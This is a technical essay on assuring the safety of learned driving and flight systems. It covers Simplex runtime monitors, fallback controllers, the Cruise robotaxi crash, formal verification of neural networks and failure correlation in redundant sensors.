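Tesla and Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, disagree about whether more data will keep removing rare failures. Mobileye's *Are We on the Edge of a ChatGPT Moment for Autonomous Driving* argues that end-to-end learning may reach a few hours between failures, but that each further tenfold improvement will be harder than the last. It cites a live demonstration by Elon Musk in which Tesla's software managed roughly one hour between failures. Tesla has since removed safety drivers from some cars, which suggests great progress but doesn't establish a failure rate.

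Tesla could largely settle the matter by publishing each release's failures per mile on comparable roads and the amount of data used to train it. If every tenfold increase in data kept cutting failures by about the same factor, Mobileye would be wrong. If the factor shrank from ten to three and then to one and a half, more data alone would be unlikely to make deaths rare enough.

Experiments could also test whether interfaces lose important information. A developer could train two driving systems on the same data, allow only a list of objects to pass from perception to planning in one of them, and compare their collisions in simulation and supervised driving. Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios that the company had found pure end-to-end systems unable to meet its safety bar at its scale, but the interview contains no figures. Because Waymo has a stake in the answer, outsiders would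 need to repeat the comparison.

The important test of the fourth premise is whether guards prevent more harm than they cause. A company can record every intervention and simulate what would have happened without it. If a guard intervened 1,000 times, prevented 40 collisions and caused five equally serious ones by braking suddenly, it would be worth having. If it prevented three and caused eight, Kendall would be right about that guard. The company would also have to examine collisions in which the guard did nothing, because the intervention records would miss failures caused by a blind spot the guard shares with the driver.

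Elluswamy claims that engineers can ask the network why it made a decision, which bears on the third premise. But the explanation the network generates may have little to do with what caused the decision. If the explanation for slowing down is a cyclist, engineers can remove the cyclist from a simulation of the scene and check whether the car still slows down. The third premise would be weaker if explanations passed thousands of such tests in unfamiliar scenes and helped engineers predict failures.

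No experiment can decide how much evidence a company needs before it exposes people to risk. If Tesla's robotaxis drove a billion miles with far fewer deaths than human drivers cause, that would be strong evidence that its approach works on those roads, but it would not show that Tesla had good grounds when it removed the safety drivers. Similarly, in Clifford's example, a shipowner who stifles his doubts about his ship and sends it to sea is still at fault if it arrives safely.

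Some people would demand more than good grounds. Christian Senger, who runs Volkswagen's autonomous driving business, says in Autocar's *A ride in UK's first autonomous taxi reveals the future* that European regulators will not accept end-to-end AI because companies cannot prove how it works. Volkswagen would gain from such a refusal, since it uses a Mobileye system with both AI-led and rule-based parts. A regulator who required this proof would reject even an opaque network inside well-tested limits. The five premises do not support that requirement, because the limits could still give the company good grounds.

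## Monitors that override a learned controller

A monitor outside the learned component has to detect when harm is close and have a safer action available. The standard design for this is the Simplex architecture, pioneered by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, explain that engineers first used it to try out new and complicated controllers on safety-critical systems.

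A Simplex system has two controllers. One is capable but untrusted, such as a neural network that drives smoothly through traffic. The other is simple enough for engineers to verify, and may do nothing except brake. Many times a second, a monitor decides which one is in command.

1. Sensors measure the system's state, which for a car includes its speed and its distance from obstacles.
2. The learned controller proposes an action, such as holding the current speed.
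3. The monitor works out the state that would follow and checks whether the simple controller could still keep the car safe from there.
4. If it could, the car carries out the proposal. If not, the simple controller takes over.
5. Once the car is well clear of danger, the monitor hands command back to the learned controller.

The car then stays safe whatever the learned controller proposes, as long as the monitor and the simple controller work. Mathematical proof is the right way to show that the simple controller works.

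### The recoverable set

The recoverable set contains the states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for its proofs in which the system must start inside the set. The simple controller must also have a safe action from every state in the set that leads to another state in the set, so the system never runs out of safe actions.

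Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres a second towards a stationary obstacle, and its simple controller brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the brakes take half a second to engage, the car covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres before it starts to slow, and another 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres while braking. The monitor must therefore act before the gap falls below 26.25 metres. If the monitor checks the gap every tenth of a second, the car moves 1.5 metres between checks, so the monitor has to intervene at any check where the gap is under 27.75 metres.

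If a wet road halves the braking to 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 45 metres to stop. A monitor that still waited until the obstacle was 26.25 metres away would let the car hit it at about 10.6 metres per second (38 km/h). If engineers set the monitor to assume a wet road at all times, it would brake almost 19 metres earlier than necessary on dry roads.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to reduce this loss by calculating recoverable sets for many conditions in advance. The monitor then uses the set that fits the current conditions, and it can also choose among several simple controllers. On a small wheeled robot, the monitor's decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time available in each control cycle.

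### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two Simplex systems around neural networks. In one, a network with 769 parameters balances a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. The monitor combines the system's two angles and the speeds at which they are changing into an index, which is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. If the index passes 1, a conventional controller takes over, and the network resumes control only when the index falls below 0.1. The wide gap between these thresholds keeps control from switching back and forth. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network began to lose control of it, and the conventional controller restored its balance.

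This monitor omits part of step 3. It checks the pendulum's current state but not its predicted next state, so a single bad command could in principle carry the pendulum past recovery. Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious. They never saw a command cause such a failure, which is enough to justify the omission for a laboratory pendulum but would be weak justification for a car.

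The other system is a rover that drives itself along a 20-metre corridor. Its monitor has no learned component and uses only lidar distances to slow the rover near walls and obstacles and stop it when they are very close. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor sent a stop command within a tenth of a second. They also simulated a cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor limited the speed where the walls were near, and the rover finished the course. However, the experimenters had set small sideways safety distances, because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide.

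### Monitors that need no learned perception

Keeping a drone inside a fixed block of airspace is among the easiest monitoring problems, because the monitor needs only the drone's position and speed and a map of the boundary. Suppose the drone flies straight towards the boundary at 20 metres a second and can turn with a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared. Its turning circle has a radius of 20² / 5 = 80 metres, and a half-second delay adds 10 metres, so the monitor must trigger the turn at least 90 metres from the boundary.

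The ground is nearly as convenient for a monitor, because engineers can map it in advance. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Pilots fly undamaged jets into the ground when they are disoriented, overloaded, or knocked unconscious by the forces in a tight turn. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

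The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. One of the pilots was a trainee who lost consciousness in flight, and the system flew the recovery, according to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. The laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of ground collisions. If that is right, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. The F-35 has had the system since 2019.

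This is good evidence that an automatic override can work in service for years. An unconscious pilot diving at the ground would almost certainly have crashed without it. But the counts come from the system's developers, and they leave out any needless pull-ups and any crashes the system failed to prevent. The untrusted controller here is also a human pilot, not a neural network, though this makes little difference to the monitor, which needs only the aircraft's path and the terrain.

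The decision is also easier for Auto GCAS than for a car's monitor. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists a design requirement that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. It can wait because climbing is nearly always safe for a jet about to crash, and the pilot can override the system.

### Monitors that have to recognise something

In the braking example, the monitor had to know that the gap was 26.25 metres. If it shares the car's perception and that perception has missed a pedestrian, the monitor calculates the gap as if the road were empty and does not intervene. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that perception errors pass into the world model in this way. They propose a Simplex layer around machines that use large AI models, with perception components that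 report "unknown" when their assumptions fail so that the monitor can be cautious.

A monitor can avoid some of the difficulty by asking an easier question. It does not need to know that an object is a pedestrian in order to brake for it, only that something solid is in the way. Perception Simplex, an earlier system by some of the same researchers as *Synergistic Simplex*, answers this with conventional geometry applied to lidar measurements. Its detector is guaranteed to find an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever

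y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The guarantee covers low objects only at short range. If k were 0.02 and b were 0.1 metres, the detector would be certain to find anything taller than about 63 centimetres at 26.25 metres, which includes nearly everyone on their feet. It would be certain to find a person lying on the road, 30 centimetres high, only within 10 metres. To be sure of stopping for that person, the car in the braking example could go no faster than about 8.4 metres a second (30 km/h).

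Braking is also the wrong response to some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which the emergency braking on current cars helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions.

### When a monitor may use learned outputs

Perception Simplex brakes more often than necessary because it cannot determine whether an obstacle is in the car's own lane. A learned lane detector could provide this information, but safety standards forbid safety components from relying on software that nobody can verify. Bansal and colleagues prove that an exception is possible under certain conditions.

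Bansal and colleagues map which functions in the car depend on which others. The monitor guards against mistakes by the learned obstacle detector. It may use another learned output, such as the lane markings, if neither that output nor the detector depends on the other. A failure of the detector alone then still cannot cause a crash. The monitor may not use anything the detector depends on, because one fault could then affect both. Bansal and colleagues also exclude outputs calculated from the detector's results, which would need a different analysis.

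The exception makes a crash more likely than under Perception Simplex when the lane detector and the obstacle detector fail together. Suppose a lane fault leads to a crash 20% of the time and an unguarded obstacle fault 50% of the time, and a lane fault causes the monitor to err 40% of the time. With both faults present, the chance of a crash is 60% with no monitor, 20% with Perception Simplex and 36% with the new design. Bansal and colleagues accept this because neither design guarantees safety when the lane detector is wrong. They compare correct lanes to working brakes, which any car needs.

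That comparison is a little too favourable. A half-metre error in the lane markings might not affect the steering and yet place a cyclist just outside the lane, where the monitor no longer brakes for her. In the experiments, one network also produced both the lane and obstacle outputs from the same camera and lidar inputs. Neither output depended on the other, but bad input could make both wrong, a shared failure.

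The experiments took place in a driving simulator, in clear weather with no traffic. The researchers recorded the network's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, as if the network had missed it. They ran each design ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it in the next lane.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
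|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Using the lane markings recovered most of the lost performance without adding collisions, though the completed runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the unguarded network. Ten runs without a collision would, on their own, be consistent with a collision rate as high as 26%, so confidence in the design has to come mainly from the proof.

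With either monitor, the car failed to complete the route when the obstacle was in its own lane, because each run ended once the car had stopped. To address this, the full design sends the learned planner the limit its plan broke and has it produce a new plan before the monitor overrides it. If the new plan passes the check, the car follows it. Otherwise, the car brakes. In a separate simulation, with a planner that could accept such corrections, the car got past the obstacle and finished 29 of 39 runs.

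The proof assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are either still or moving away from the car, which makes it useful on motorways where a barrier separates oncoming traffic. It does not cover a pedestrian crossing the road, which Bansal and colleagues call an open problem.

### The Cruise crash

Every Simplex design assumes that a safe action exists. For a car, engineers usually take this to be stopping or pulling over. The industry calls the resulting state a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that its risk need not be minimal. He uses two investigations commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct the October 2023 crash in San Francisco, in which one of the company's robotaxis dragged a pedestrian.

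At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, the empty robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light changed, a woman began to cross the road on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

The robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour while the pedestrian was in its lane, because a learned component had correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman thinks the acceleration may have broken a California rule that requires drivers to take care around pedestrians in a crosswalk. Just under five seconds before the robotaxi hit her, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not account for collisions between other road users. The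 Nissan struck her at 21.7 miles an hour, and its driver fled.

The impact threw her into the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres in front of it, when it was travelling at 18.4 miles an hour. The car in the braking example would have needed 9.8 metres to stop from that speed. But Exponent, the engineering firm Cruise had hired, found that braking at the moment she entered the lane would have avoided any contact, even allowing for the delay in the robotaxi's brakes. This contradicted Cruise's statement that its car "unavoidably struck her". The software had largely lost track of her when she entered the lane and did not order braking for another half a second. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour and ran over her with a front wheel.

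The car stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath, and started moving again a twentieth of a second later. Cruise's software was meant to keep the car stopped after some collisions and pull over after others, depending partly on where the car was hit. It wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, so it pulled over. A mapping error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour, with her feet and lower legs in view of one of its cameras. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, by which time the car was already moving.

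The Cruise robotaxi could have kept dragging the pedestrian for 100 feet. According to Luu's notes on the investigation, one wheel was spinning against her leg, and the software misclassified the resulting difference in wheel speeds as a failed sensor and stopped the car. Firefighters freed her with heavy rescue tools. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) records that she survived with severe injuries.

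By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. The company played, or tried to play, a video of it in meetings with officials, but connection problems probably spoiled the video in three of them. Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging in any of the meetings. The law firm whose report Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator found no proof that the staff meant to mislead anyone. Cruise's chief executive resigned after California suspended the company's permits.

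### What counts as a safe fallback

The pull-over was a fallback, and it made the woman's injuries worse. Even a mathematically verified pull-over would have rested on the assumption that nobody was under the car. Staying still would have been right in this case, but it is wrong on a railway crossing or in the path of an ambulance. A car therefore needs more than one fallback, and to choose between them it has to sense its surroundings, which may be hardest just after a crash. The robotaxi's lidar could barely sense the area next to and beneath the car.

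Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 vehicles. It said the new software would have kept the car where it was, and estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. According to Luu's notes, Cruise had driven more than 5 million miles before this crash without injuring a pedestrian. At the estimated rates, driving 5 million miles had a 5% to 39% chance of revealing the fault. Engineers were more likely to find it by asking in advance what could be under a car that has just hit something.

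Koopman thinks a car should not move after a collision until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath it. He thinks a short wait for remote staff is justified even if it blocks traffic. He suspects that Cruise was under pressure to clear the road quickly after widely publicised incidents in which its cars had stopped and caused jams. Remote staff can be wrong, as one was about the school bus in Austin. But a jam of a few minutes is better than the risk of driving over someone, and staying still after hitting an unidentified object requires less perception than choosing a place to pull over.

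Two simple checks limited the harm. The robotaxi braked before the impact because it detected something in the road ahead, even though the software no longer reliably classified it as a pedestrian. The wheel-speed check then stopped the car, which was dragging the pedestrian. Neither check depended on recognising a person, which supports the case for simple monitors, although both acted late.

### False alarms, lost performance and new faults

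Since learned drivers rarely make deadly mistakes, most of a monitor's interventions may be needless. Suppose a learned driver makes a deadly mistake at one junction in a million, and its monitor catches 99% of these mistakes but also brakes needlessly at one junction in 10,000. The monitor will make about 100 needless stops for each justified one. It is still worth having if a needless stop does less than a hundredth of the harm of a deadly mistake, which is likely on a quiet street and less certain with a lorry close behind. In August 2024, Cruise recalled 1,194 vehicles because they could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from the rear, according to Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024).

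Developers who find false alarms intolerable may weaken the monitor, as Uber did in Tempe when it delayed its own emergency braking and disabled Volvo's. The learned controller can also adapt to the monitor. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the controller may have to avoid a manoeuvre it has correctly classified as safe, because the manoeuvre would set off the emergency brakes.

A monitor can also cause failures. Switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each is stable alone. The monitor also needs its own share of the computer and sensors, and it must respond in time. In the pendulum experiment, the slowest round trip through the neural network took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the single faulty sensor led to crashes because an automatic function kept pushing the nose down and the pilots could not overcome it. Any system that can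 override the driver needs assurance against acting wrongly as well as against failing to act.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest putting a gentler layer between the learned driver and the emergency brakes. Nuclear power stations have such a layer, which keeps the reactor within safe limits so that it seldom needs a full shutdown, which is disruptive and expensive. In their car example, the learned driver identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system, which detects only an obstruction, would brake hard at the last moment. A middle layer would have detected the obstruction earlier and changed lanes. This layer would probably use machine learning too, so its assurance would be weak, but it would only have to make emergency braking rare enough for people to tolerate.

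## Mathematical proof of safety properties

A fallback controller has to work at any speed and distance at which the monitor might activate it, and engineers cannot test every combination. A mathematical proof can cover them all by showing that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set, given a model of the system and its surroundings.

In the braking example, the property is that the car stops before it reaches the obstacle. The inputs are all speeds up to 15 metres a second and all gaps of at least 26.25 metres. The model consists of the car's assumed brake delay and its braking rate on a dry road. A few lines of algebra prove the property for all of the infinitely many combinations of speed and gap. The algebra is still correct on a wet road, but the proof no longer applies to the car because its braking rate is lower than the model assumes.

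A neural network is a mathematical function too, so engineers can prove things about its output even if nobody understands how it works.

### A proof for two neurons

Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so its output for a number z is max(0, z).

Suppose a tiny network takes a car's distance x from the centre of its lane, in metres, with negative values to the left. It outputs the size y of a steering correction, in degrees:

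h₁ = max(0, 2x)

h₂ = max(0, −2x)

y = h₁ + h₂

An engineer wants to prove that the correction never exceeds 3 degrees while the car is within a metre of the centre, so she propagates the bounds on x through the network.

1. Since x is between −1 and 1, both 2x and −2x are between −2 and 2.
2. The ReLUs remove the negative values, so h₁ and h₂ are each between 0 and 2.
3. Adding them puts y between 0 and 4.

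This doesn't prove the property, because 4 is more than 3. The bound is too loose because it allows both neurons to reach 2 together, which would require the car to be on both sides of the lane at once. The engineer therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, h₂ is 0, and if x is zero or less, h₁ is 0. In both cases y is at most 2. The two cases cover every position, so the correction never exceeds 2 degrees.

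*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the best current tools all propagate bounds and split the problem into cases. The main difficulty is the number of cases. Each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with 300 of them could require up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

### The collision-avoidance networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified neural networks from an early prototype for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Engineers had replaced the system's two-gigabyte lookup table with 45 networks that together took up less than three megabytes. Each network uses the distance, direction and heading of another aircraft and the speeds of both to score five options: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system recommends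 the option with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a mistake in an encounter that was not simulated.

Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear inequalities (unrelated to the Simplex architecture for monitors). It lets ReLUs have inconsistent values at first and repairs them one at a time, splitting into cases only when the same ReLU keeps needing repair. If it exhausts every case without finding a violation, it has proved the property.

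One property was that the score for "clear of conflict" should never exceed 1,500 when the other aircraft is much slower and at least 17 kilometres away. Katz and colleagues proved this for 41 networks in about four and a half days of computing, but ran out of time on the other four. They also found a network that could give the wrong advice when the two aircraft were far apart vertically. This confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

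Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the other aircraft was distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the fault was in the property. The behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

None of these proofs shows that aircraft following the advice will avoid colliding. Proving that would also require a model of how the aircraft move, which Katz and colleagues left to later work.

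### What current tools can prove

In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 collision-avoidance problems, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table gives its results on six sets of problems.

| Network | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
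|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 13,000 parameters | Advice obeys stated rules | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Controller for taxiing aircraft, 203,000 parameters | Output stays close to a simpler formula | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Controller for a small drone | Flight is stable within a stated region | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier, 138 million parameters | Small pixel changes leave the label unchanged | 18 | 0 | 0 |
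| Simplified object detector | Small pixel changes do not hide the object | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic sign classifiers, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Small pixel changes leave the label unchanged | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how useful a proof about it is. VGG-16 is about 10,000 times larger than a collision-avoidance network, but each of its 18 verification problems concerns slight changes to a single image, in some cases to a single pixel. The collision-avoidance properties cover whole ranges of distances, angles and speeds. No tool proved any of the traffic sign properties, and for most of them α,β-CROWN found a small change to the image that altered the label.

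Developers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but such networks often have low accuracy. One such network in the competition correctly labels 57% of a standard set of small photographs, and is provably robust on only 35% of the set when every pixel value may change by up to 8 steps out of 255.

Verifiers make mistakes too. NeuralSAT, for example, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they generally accept a reported proof unless another tool refutes it. On 200 problems about vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, the tool ACT reported 200 proofs and α,β-CROWN only 123. The designers of those problems had removed most of the ones with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily have gone unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, which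 is a reason to doubt its 77 extra proofs.

Rounding is another problem, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic but computers round. In the steering example this hardly matters, because the proved maximum of 2 is well below the limit of 3. It could matter if the proved maximum were 2.9999999.

### How hard the problem is

Katz and colleagues showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a stated set makes a ReLU network violate a property. Their proof turns a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions of the form "a or b or c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. If true is 1 and false is 0, a single ReLU can check one condition:

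y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

The result is 0 if a, b and c are all false and 1 otherwise. With n conditions, the sum of the results reaches n only if every condition holds. (Katz and colleagues add further ReLUs to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A tool that could always decide quickly whether the sum can reach n could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT problem, and so every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists think no such tool can exist, though nobody has proved it. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification is already hard in this sense for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

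Some results relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) used it to argue that verification time must rise steeply with a network's layers and inputs. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Fortnow and Gasarch discussed on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. The bound on verification time may still be true, but that argument no longer supports it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weaker hypothesis, which is still plausible, can support weaker versions of such results.

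The NP-completeness proof still stands because it does not use the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The refutation of that hypothesis also will not make verifiers faster in practice. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), algorithms of this type offer no advantage on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and real networks are often much easier to verify. Reluplex needed about 1.5 million splits to prove the 1,500-point limit for 41 networks, a tiny fraction of 2^300. Engineers therefore learn more about what they can verify by trying it than by relying on complexity theory.

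### Why pedestrians have no definition in pixels

To prove that a detector never misses a pedestrian, an engineer would have to state the property for every image that shows a pedestrian. A verifier processes an image as a list of numbers, so she would need a formula that separates the lists showing a pedestrian from all the others. Nobody has such a formula, which is why developers train detectors on examples. If somebody wrote one, the car could use it in place of the network.

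Robustness properties avoid the problem by starting from a photograph that a person has already labelled, but they cover only images that match it almost pixel for pixel. If the pedestrian takes one step, many pixels change greatly and the proof no longer applies. A network that never reported a pedestrian would also be perfectly robust, since no change to an image would alter its answer. One set of problems in the competition uses physical movements of the camera instead, but these are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

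The problems about taxiing aircraft use a more promising method. A second network generates the camera's view from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for other variation in the scene. Engineers can then prove that a property holds at every position in a range without defining what a taxiway looks like. The proof covers only the images the second network can generate, and real cameras will produce others. If a similar generator for street scenes had been trained on too few images of people in yellow, the proof might not cover the same construction worker that the detector misses.

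### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Because the specification is about effects in the world, it can refer to a collision without defining what a pedestrian looks like in pixels.

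The drone problems in the competition already have all three parts on a small scale: a model of the drone's motion, a stability property and a verifier. But the model is itself a small neural network trained to approximate how the drone flies, so the proofs apply to a real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

Bloomfield and Rushby regard proposals for guaranteed safe AI as speculative because they think nobody yet understands machine learning well enough to prevent faults altogether. They wrote this before the latest advances in AI mathematics, which should make verification easier, though they help less with the world model.

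A world model for city driving has to assume something about how pedestrians behave, and only observation can support that assumption. A model that instead allowed for the worst would let a pedestrian step in front of the car at any moment. A pedestrian standing a metre from the car's path can do so in about a second, while the car in the braking example needs three seconds to stop from 15 metres a second, so no verifier could prove that a car driving past at that speed will never hit her. For city driving, "speculative" still seems the right word, but it is too pessimistic for an emergency brake or a collision-avoidance adviser, whose surroundings engineers can describe with a few equations.

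### Combining learned and symbolic parts

In 2026, Zheng and colleagues proposed a more modest programme than proving a whole large AI model correct. Learned perception would produce an explicit description of the objects in a scene, their positions and their movements, because safety requirements refer to these rather than to pixels. Symbolic software would then reason about the scene by applying explicit rules to this description, and engineers can prove properties of that software.

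Contracts connect the components by stating what each one assumes and what it guarantees in return. The perception component might guarantee that it lists every pedestrian within 40 metres and places each one to within half a metre. Assuming that guarantee holds, engineers can prove that a car travelling at 15 metres a second stops in time for a stationary pedestrian, provided it starts to react when the listed gap is at least 26.75 metres. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research that verified a learned emergency-braking controller together with a model of the vehicle.

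The guarantee about perception is now precise enough to test, but it still needs statistical evidence because it concerns real streets. If perception breaks its guarantee in one encounter in 10,000, the planner's proof does not cover that encounter. The developer can replace the perception network without redoing the planner's proof, as long as it can show that the new network meets the same contract.

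Converting learned output to symbols can introduce new mistakes, for instance by discarding the network's uncertainty, as Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy complained. The planner then reasons correctly from a false description. Zheng and colleagues propose that the interface pass on the uncertainty and that engineers verify that each conversion preserves whatever the later proofs depend on.

### When AI writes the proofs

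AI has already greatly reduced the work that verification takes. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, only 56 fewer than the winner, which builds on research going back to 2018. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck and one from the winner.

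That record is encouraging, but it does not justify trusting every proof from a program that an AI wrote. Zheng and colleagues recommend that the AI only propose a proof and that a separate, much simpler program check it. If the check fails, the AI uses the error to try again. The AI can then be unreliable without doing harm, because a sound checker rejects faulty proofs. The competition requires tools to supply a counterexample when they refute a property, but it does not yet require a checkable proof when they claim to have established one. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal.

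Proofs that took little effort would be especially useful for software that changes often, because a developer could prove the same properties again for every release but could never repeat hundreds of millions of miles of driving each time.

The developer still has to choose which properties to prove. AI can suggest requirements that engineers forgot, but a proof checker cannot determine whether a requirement matches what people want. Zheng and colleagues warn that a generated specification may be consistent but fail to express the intention behind it.

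Making proofs easier to produce helps engineers find specifications that are too strict, but not ones that are too weak. If a property is too strict, the verifier finds a counterexample, which someone can examine and judge to be acceptable behaviour, as happened with the 35 collision-avoidance networks. But the proof succeeds when a property is too weak, so nothing prompts anyone to look again. For example, suppose engineers require a car to stop for a school bus with flashing lights but forget to specify how long it must wait. A verifier could prove that the car always complies, even though the car could drive off while children are crossing.

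## Redundancy and the assumption of independent failures

A proof about a car's planner assumes that perception has found the objects in the road. Perception will sometimes miss one, and the natural remedy is redundancy, which means adding a second component that does the same job. Two identical forward-facing cameras are redundant because if a stone cracks one lens, the other camera still works. But low sun will dazzle both at once, and if both feed the same detector, it will probably miss the same unfamiliar pedestrian in both images.

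Redundant components are diverse if they differ in design, training data or the physics they rely on, which makes a single cause less likely to make them all fail. A camera and a radar are diverse because a radar sends out its own radio waves and works in glare. They are redundant only for jobs that both can do. A radar can detect a lorry ahead but not the colour of a traffic light, so a car with one camera and one radar has no redundancy for traffic lights.

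Defence in depth arranges protections in layers, so that a later layer limits the harm when an earlier one fails. For example, a driving system steers through ordinary traffic, while a separate emergency brake acts only when a collision is close. The layers may still share a weakness. In September 2026, Tesla began releasing software that can take over from a human driver and steer around a collision when braking may not be enough. It uses the same camera-based software as Tesla's normal self-driving mode, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving will now overtake manual driving to avoid disaster* (2026). It could help a driver who is looking at the back seat, but it is a poor backup for the self-driving mode, whose weaknesses it may share.

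### The arithmetic of two channels

Suppose a car has two channels for detecting obstacles, each with its own sensor and software, and each misses one obstacle in 10,000. The car is in danger when both miss the same one:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

If the failures are independent, the second channel still fails only once in 10,000 encounters where the first has failed, so both fail together once in 100 million encounters. If the second channel instead fails in one of every 100 encounters where the first has failed, both fail together once in a million encounters. That is 100 times as often, even though the second channel still catches 99% of the first one's misses. The correlation between the two channels' failures is only about 0.01, which most researchers would consider negligible.

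Failures can coincide even if the channels have no parts in common. Suppose 1% of obstacles are hard to detect, perhaps because they are low and dark, and each channel misses 1% of these and none of the others. Each channel then misses one obstacle in 10,000 overall. If the channels' misses are independent among the hard obstacles, both channels miss one obstacle in a million overall. Multiplying their overall miss rates would give one in 100 million.

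### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

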